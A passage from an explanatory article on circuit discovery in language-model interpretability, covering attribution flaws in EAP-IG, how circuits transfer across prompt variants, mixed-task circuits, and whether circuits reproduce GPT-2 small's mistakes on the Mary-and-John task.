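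They trace part of the first kind to a flaw in EAP-IG, which multiplies an edge's total change in activation by the average slope of the output. Suppose an activation rises by 3 while the slope is 1, then by 1 while the slope is 0.2. The output rises by 3.2, but EAP-IG gives 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. Their alternative, CEAP, multiplies each change by the slope at that step and gets 3.2. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts for the same task, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, with similar faithfulness.

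Better scores don't remove the effect of wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement sentences in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between them. The team concludes that a single circuit covering every way of expressing a task may be impossible to find. (They consider the third kind of variation mostly harmless, because extreme scores tend to occur when the model's own response is small.)

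Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model processes the templates differently, as the copying study showed. Each template's circuit must also be tested on the other template. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran tests of this kind in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They made 32 variants of four tasks by changing the wording, the complexity or the kind of items involved, then compared 136 pairs of variants across three models. In 43 pairs, each circuit worked about as well on the other variant as that variant's own circuit did. In 86 pairs, only one of the two circuits worked that well on the other variant, and in seven, neither did.

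One task lists which object is in which box and asks about one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for the first object in the list had a faithfulness score of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth object. Changing the answer's position therefore seems to change the computation in a way that changing word frequency does not. Overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred both ways or only one, because the median IoU was 54% for pairs of circuits that transferred both ways and 55% for pairs that transferred only one way.

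Rai and colleagues also mixed two tasks on purpose. The table shows faithfulness scores for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that each contain 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found on a mixture of the addition and boxes tasks can do both, but neither single-task circuit can do the other task. Most of the mixture circuit's edges are also in the single-task circuits, with 28% in both, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the boxes circuit and 2% in neither. A researcher who mistook the mixture for a single task would see high scores and might look for one mechanism when there are two.

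These figures also show that a 5% budget can be loose. The mixed circuit contains only 43% of the addition circuit's edges but scores just as well on addition. Unless edges from the boxes circuit helped, the addition circuit didn't need more than half of its edges for that score.

To avoid such mixtures, Rai and colleagues propose first grouping prompts by their edge scores, then finding a circuit for each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test, which seems wise because scores from a single prompt can be noisy.

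### Circuits that get right what the model gets wrong

A circuit that explains a model's behaviour should make the same mistakes as the model. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) compared circuits with GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, separating the prompts the model got right from those it got wrong. They replaced everything outside each circuit with average activations.

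| Circuit | Size | Faithfulness score | Same choice when the model is right | Same choice when the model is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found by hand | 26 heads | 0.96 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 edges | 1.17 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| Edge Pruning | about 260 edges | 1.49 | 98.3% | 11.4% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 edges | 0.99 | 99.1% | 41.7% |

The answer is always one of two names, so a circuit that disagrees with the model's wrong answer gives the right one. The hand-found circuit gave the right name on about 85% of the prompts the model got wrong. Average scores barely reflect this disagreement because the model is rarely wrong. In one test set of 26,000 prompts, the model made only 225 mistakes, so a circuit could reproduce none of them and still agree with the model on 99% of prompts.

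The goal in all three automated searches was to match the model's full set of probabilities, including on prompts it got wrong. Giving these mistakes half the total weight in an ACDC search raised agreement on them from 9.3% to 37.0%, but lowered agreement on correct answers from 98.7% to 91.0%.

One possible explanation is that the model makes its mistakes by small margins, so any small disturbance can reverse them. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the mistakes with correct answers that had equally small margins. This removed the gap for some multiple-choice science questions. One circuit in Llama-3.1 8B agreed with 80.0% of all correct answers, 46.7% of the narrow-margin correct answers and 54.9% of the mistakes. On the Mary-and-John task, a gap remained for every circuit.

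The result doesn't hold in every case. An EAP-IG circuit for Python documentation reproduced 69.4% of the model's mistakes and 65.6% of its correct answers. The replacement value also matters. With activations from other prompts instead of averages, the hand-found Mary-and-John circuit reproduced 40.6% of the mistakes, though its agreement on correct answers fell to 91.2%.

Agreement on mistakes can also rise for uninteresting reasons. Some changes to the replacement values increased it, but adding a constant to the wrong name's logit reproduced at least as many mistakes.

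Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for the parts that the hand-found circuit lacked. They searched 3,574 possible additions, each one attention head at one kind of position in the sentence, and selected 63. On new prompts, the extended circuit reproduced 75.1% of the model's mistakes, up from 14.2%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions and a constant shift towards the wrong name both did worse. In one example, the restored heads changed which name the name movers attended to, and the circuit then gave the model's wrong answer, "Courtney", instead of "Sara".
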